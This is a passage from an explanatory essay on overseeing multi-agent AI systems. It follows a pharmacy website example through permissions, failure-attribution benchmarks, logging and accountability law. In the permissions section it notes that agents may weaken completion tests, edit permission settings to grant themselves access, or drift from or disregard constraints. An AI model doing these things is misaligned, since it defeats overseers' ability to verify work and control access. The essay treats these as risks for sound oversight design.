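For ten agents, that is an average of 1.5 hours but about 2.7 hours for the last. Meanwhile, the worker on the basket page could finish and submit it under the old rule, unless the harness rejects work from agents that have not read the latest version. In DeLM, a new log entry might not be enough however quickly the agents read it, because they could reasonably rank their original task above an entry that contradicts it. The manager would then have to replace the task in each agent's context or restart the agents.

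In a distributed design, the manager needs confirmation from all ten agents. Until the last one confirms, the agents disagree about the goal, and one that still has the old rule might undo a colleague's correct change, because under that rule an earlier warning looks like an unnecessary delay. Short sessions make it easier to update every agent. Carlini's 16 agents began every session with the same prompt, so a change to that prompt would have reached each agent at its next session. They went through nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so sessions averaged less than three hours if the agents ran continuously.

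If a change affects safety, the manager can avoid the period of disagreement by having the harness stop accepting work until every agent has confirmed the new rule or restarted. This wastes some of the agents' time, so it would be excessive for a change to the order of the customer reviews. In every design, the manager also has to change the completion test, or a site that follows the old rule will still pass. Someone then has to run the new test on the pages agents finished during the first two days.

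### Who should be able to write what

Agents cannot reliably tell who changed a rule, and any record they can write to can become corrupted, by accident or on purpose. The harness should therefore control who can write to each part.

The goal statement needs the tightest control. On the pharmacy project, the manager could be allowed to change the target and the budget, and the head pharmacist could be allowed to change the rule about the warning. Agents could propose changes, but a person would have to accept them. It might be worth letting any agent halt work that seems to break a constraint, because a person can easily restart it. But no agent should be able to relax a constraint, even temporarily.

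The progress record has to be much more open, because the agents have the information about what they have tried. Each agent should be able to add entries under its own name but not delete or rewrite another's. The harness should record test results and load times itself, so that nobody has to rely on an agent's report.

Agents should not be able to weaken the completion test used to judge their work, since weakening it is often easier than passing it. But they may be the first to notice that a test is wrong, so they could be allowed to add tests freely and challenge existing ones, while a person or an evaluator that did none of the work decides whether to remove any. PatchBoard checks every edit, which shows that software can enforce such permissions. The permission settings need the same protection as the goal statement, because an agent that can edit them can give itself access to everything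 else.

Strict permissions can cause delays. If a constraint turns out to be mistaken at midnight, the agents have to wait until morning for someone to change it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that delegating involves assigning authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up a task. How much authority to hand over depends on features of the task, including how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether anyone can undo it. The wait is therefore easier to justify for a sale of medicine, which nobody can undo once the customer has taken it, than for moving the customer reviews, which a worker can move back.

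Tomašev and colleagues recommend a steeper "authority gradient" for irreversible tasks. The term comes from aviation, where it describes a large difference in rank or experience between colleagues. But they also warn that a steep gradient discourages the junior party from raising concerns, and that language models may be reluctant to challenge a request anyway. A right to halt work would ease the conflict between the recommendation and the warning, because a worker could force someone to look at its objection without gaining the authority to decide.

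Tomašev and colleagues see a further danger in long chains of delegation. Every agent has a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions that it carries out without question. If A instructs B and B instructs C, a slight misunderstanding of A's intention can pass down the chain because no single instruction looks harmful. For example, a pharmacy worker told to load the allergy lookup last may comply. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then to check with whoever made it or ask a person.

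People can answer only so many questions, however. If 100 agents each asked their manager one question an hour and each answer took a minute, the manager would need 100 minutes to answer an hour's questions. Tomašev and colleagues treat this as a problem of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and say that the right number depends on the task and on how reliable the agents are. *AESP* (2026), which applies their framework to agents that handle money, notes that Tomašev and colleagues leave the framework's implementation to future work.

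### Which agent caused the failure?

If a customer buys the wrong medicine, the pharmacy has to find out what went wrong, which developers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for it, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

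The researchers then tried three simple automatic methods. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for naming the step was right in 14.2%. A model that read the whole log at once was better at finding the agent, while one that read it step by step was better at finding where the error occurred.

Newer methods do much better. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected. In one failed run, the system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved the correct table, but a second agent overlooked one film in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the error to the second agent. On Who&When, DeFA did best with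 the model GLM-5.2, finding the right step in 52.7% of cases. The same model found it in only 17.9% when it read the whole log without DeFA, so most of the improvement came from the method.

Accuracy varies greatly with the kind of failure. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, consists of successful runs that researchers made fail by inserting an error (*ReCast*, 2026). LongRCA Bench (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has much longer runs, in which half of the decisive errors came at least 48 steps before the end. Luo, Ling and Fang (*CoLFA*, 2026) used these long runs to test a method that traces the handoffs backwards from the final result. The table shows each study's best results.

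| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of the first three methods (May 2025) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, text only | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, 156 steps on average | CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

High scores on Who&When Pro are weak evidence that a method can find the errors behind ordinary failures. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by how likely each was to contain the decisive error. It found 90.9% of the inserted errors but only 27.1% of the errors in a set of natural failures. Having several agents seems to make the decisive error harder to find. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left the single-agent runs out of its own test on Who&When Pro because existing methods solved nearly all of them.

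Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer service runs and looked for an action that had made the goal unreachable. Only 66 runs, or 11.1%, contained one. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing. By convention, the failure in such a run is labeled at the point where the agent stopped, so always choosing the last step, without examining the run, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Likewise, if the pharmacy's agents never tested the warning on the finished site, the log will contain no entry marking when they failed to test it.

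Experts also disagree about blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought had contributed to a failure, and they disagreed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The paper therefore recommends listing several plausible causes, with the reasons for each, and first fixing the ones everyone agrees on.

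Benchmarks differ in their rules for assigning blame. In Who&When, blame goes to the earliest decisive mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns it to the last agent that was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If a pharmacy worker delayed the warning and the safety lead then approved the page, the worker would be at fault under the first rule and the safety lead under the second. A developer repairing the system could use both answers, but a company that wants to know who failed in their duty has to choose a rule first.

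### What a log has to contain

Chen and colleagues' benchmark of 220 failed runs, TraceElephant, also shows that failures are easier to trace when the log includes each agent's inputs and a description of the system as well as the agents' outputs. With this full record, an agent that searched the log found the step responsible for the failure in 30.3% of cases, compared with about 17% without the inputs and description. Accuracy in naming the responsible agent fell less, from 65.9% to about 54%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a correction would have changed the outcome, raised the accuracy for steps to 33.3%. Chen and colleagues also estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When cannot be attributed reliably, because its logs contain only outputs.

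The inputs are even more important when the question is who changed a goal. Suppose the finished site has no allergy warning. The output would be the same in each of these cases, but the rest of the log would differ:

| What happened | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| The manager dropped the requirement | A new version of the goal statement, with the manager's approval |
| The planner left it out | The warning is in the goal statement but not in the worker's instructions |
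| Compaction removed it | The warning is in the worker's context before the summary but not after it |
| The worker disregarded it | The warning was in the worker's context when it made the change |

Only the first case is a legitimate revision. Identifying it requires a log of every version of the goal statement, with the time of each change, the reason for it, and who made and approved it. Identifying the other three cases requires a record of the text each agent had in its context at each step. The harness can save each version of that text once and note which one the agent received, much as PatchBoard logs a fingerprint of what each worker has read. The log should also cover the completion test and the permission settings, because a change to either can alter what the system pursues while the goal statement stays the same.

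Gradual drift is harder to trace, because an agent can have the right text in its context throughout and still slowly stop acting on it. The log can show when its actions changed but not why. Replaying the task with a fresh agent may help. If the fresh agent has the same goal statement and files and keeps the warning, the first agent's history probably contributed to the change.

### Who answers for the harm?

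Even a complete log would not settle who should answer for the customer's injury. Dennis Thompson's 1980 article *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* describes a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson wanted to judge each person by their contribution, and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation, because both approaches ignore what individuals did. He also rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

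At the pharmacy, this would mean examining the manager who approved a completion test that did not cover the warning, the engineer who let every worker edit the allergy lookup, and perhaps the company that trained the model. But each person's part may be small or excusable while the harm is serious, and agents that cannot answer for anything did much of the rest. A later essay by Thompson, from 2014, partly addresses this problem by proposing to make particular people responsible for designing organisations so that such failures become less likely. Someone at the pharmacy would then be at fault for starting the agents without a test for the warning, even if everything that followed was excusable.

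One person may also get too much of the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions. Much of the public discussion blamed them.

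A pharmacist who approves 300 changes a day could end up in the same position. Her name would be next to the change that delayed the warning, although she had only a minute to look at it and saw only a summary. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have formal authority without real authority. One objection to Elish's metaphor is that it does not help distinguish a scapegoat from an operator who was careless. An investigator would have to ask whether the pharmacist had the information, the time and the power to stop the change. The investigator could use the log of inputs to check whether she had the information, if the log also recorded what she saw on her screen.

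Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can sometimes be responsible itself. Part of their case rests on the way groups combine judgments. Suppose three agents review the finished site, and all agree that it is safe only if every affected page has the warning and the warning appears in time:

| | Every affected page has the warning | The warning appears in time | The site is safe |
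|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on the two conditions and draws the conclusion from the results, it will declare the site safe, even though two of the three reviewers believe it isn't. Each reviewer reasoned consistently, and the voting procedure produced the verdict. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. They consider a group fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and has control over what it does.

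A team of agents might meet these conditions to some degree, but blaming it would achieve little. It has no money to compensate the customer, and it may not exist after the job ends. Blaming it could also shield the people who chose the voting procedure from blame. The argument applies better to the pharmacy as a company, which can pay compensation, change its procedures and still be there next year.

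### What current rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide or use AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice problems, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 12 requires the systems to automatically log events that help identify risks and monitor operation, and companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months.

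These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

The classification depends mainly on what a system is for, so a team of agents that sorts job applications would be covered. The pharmacy's agents probably would not, because speeding up a website is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. That could change if the pharmacy replaced its simple allergy lookup with an AI system that judged medical risks. Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for high-risk systems used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not specifically mention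 versions of a goal or messages between agents.

Singapore published guidance specifically for AI agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the country's digital ministry, MDDI, described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. The framework asks organisations to assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a later version added advice and case studies on multi-agent systems, agents from other companies, and automation bias.

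Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A pharmacy there could therefore ignore the guidance on oversight, but it would still have to answer for an allergy warning that its agents left out.
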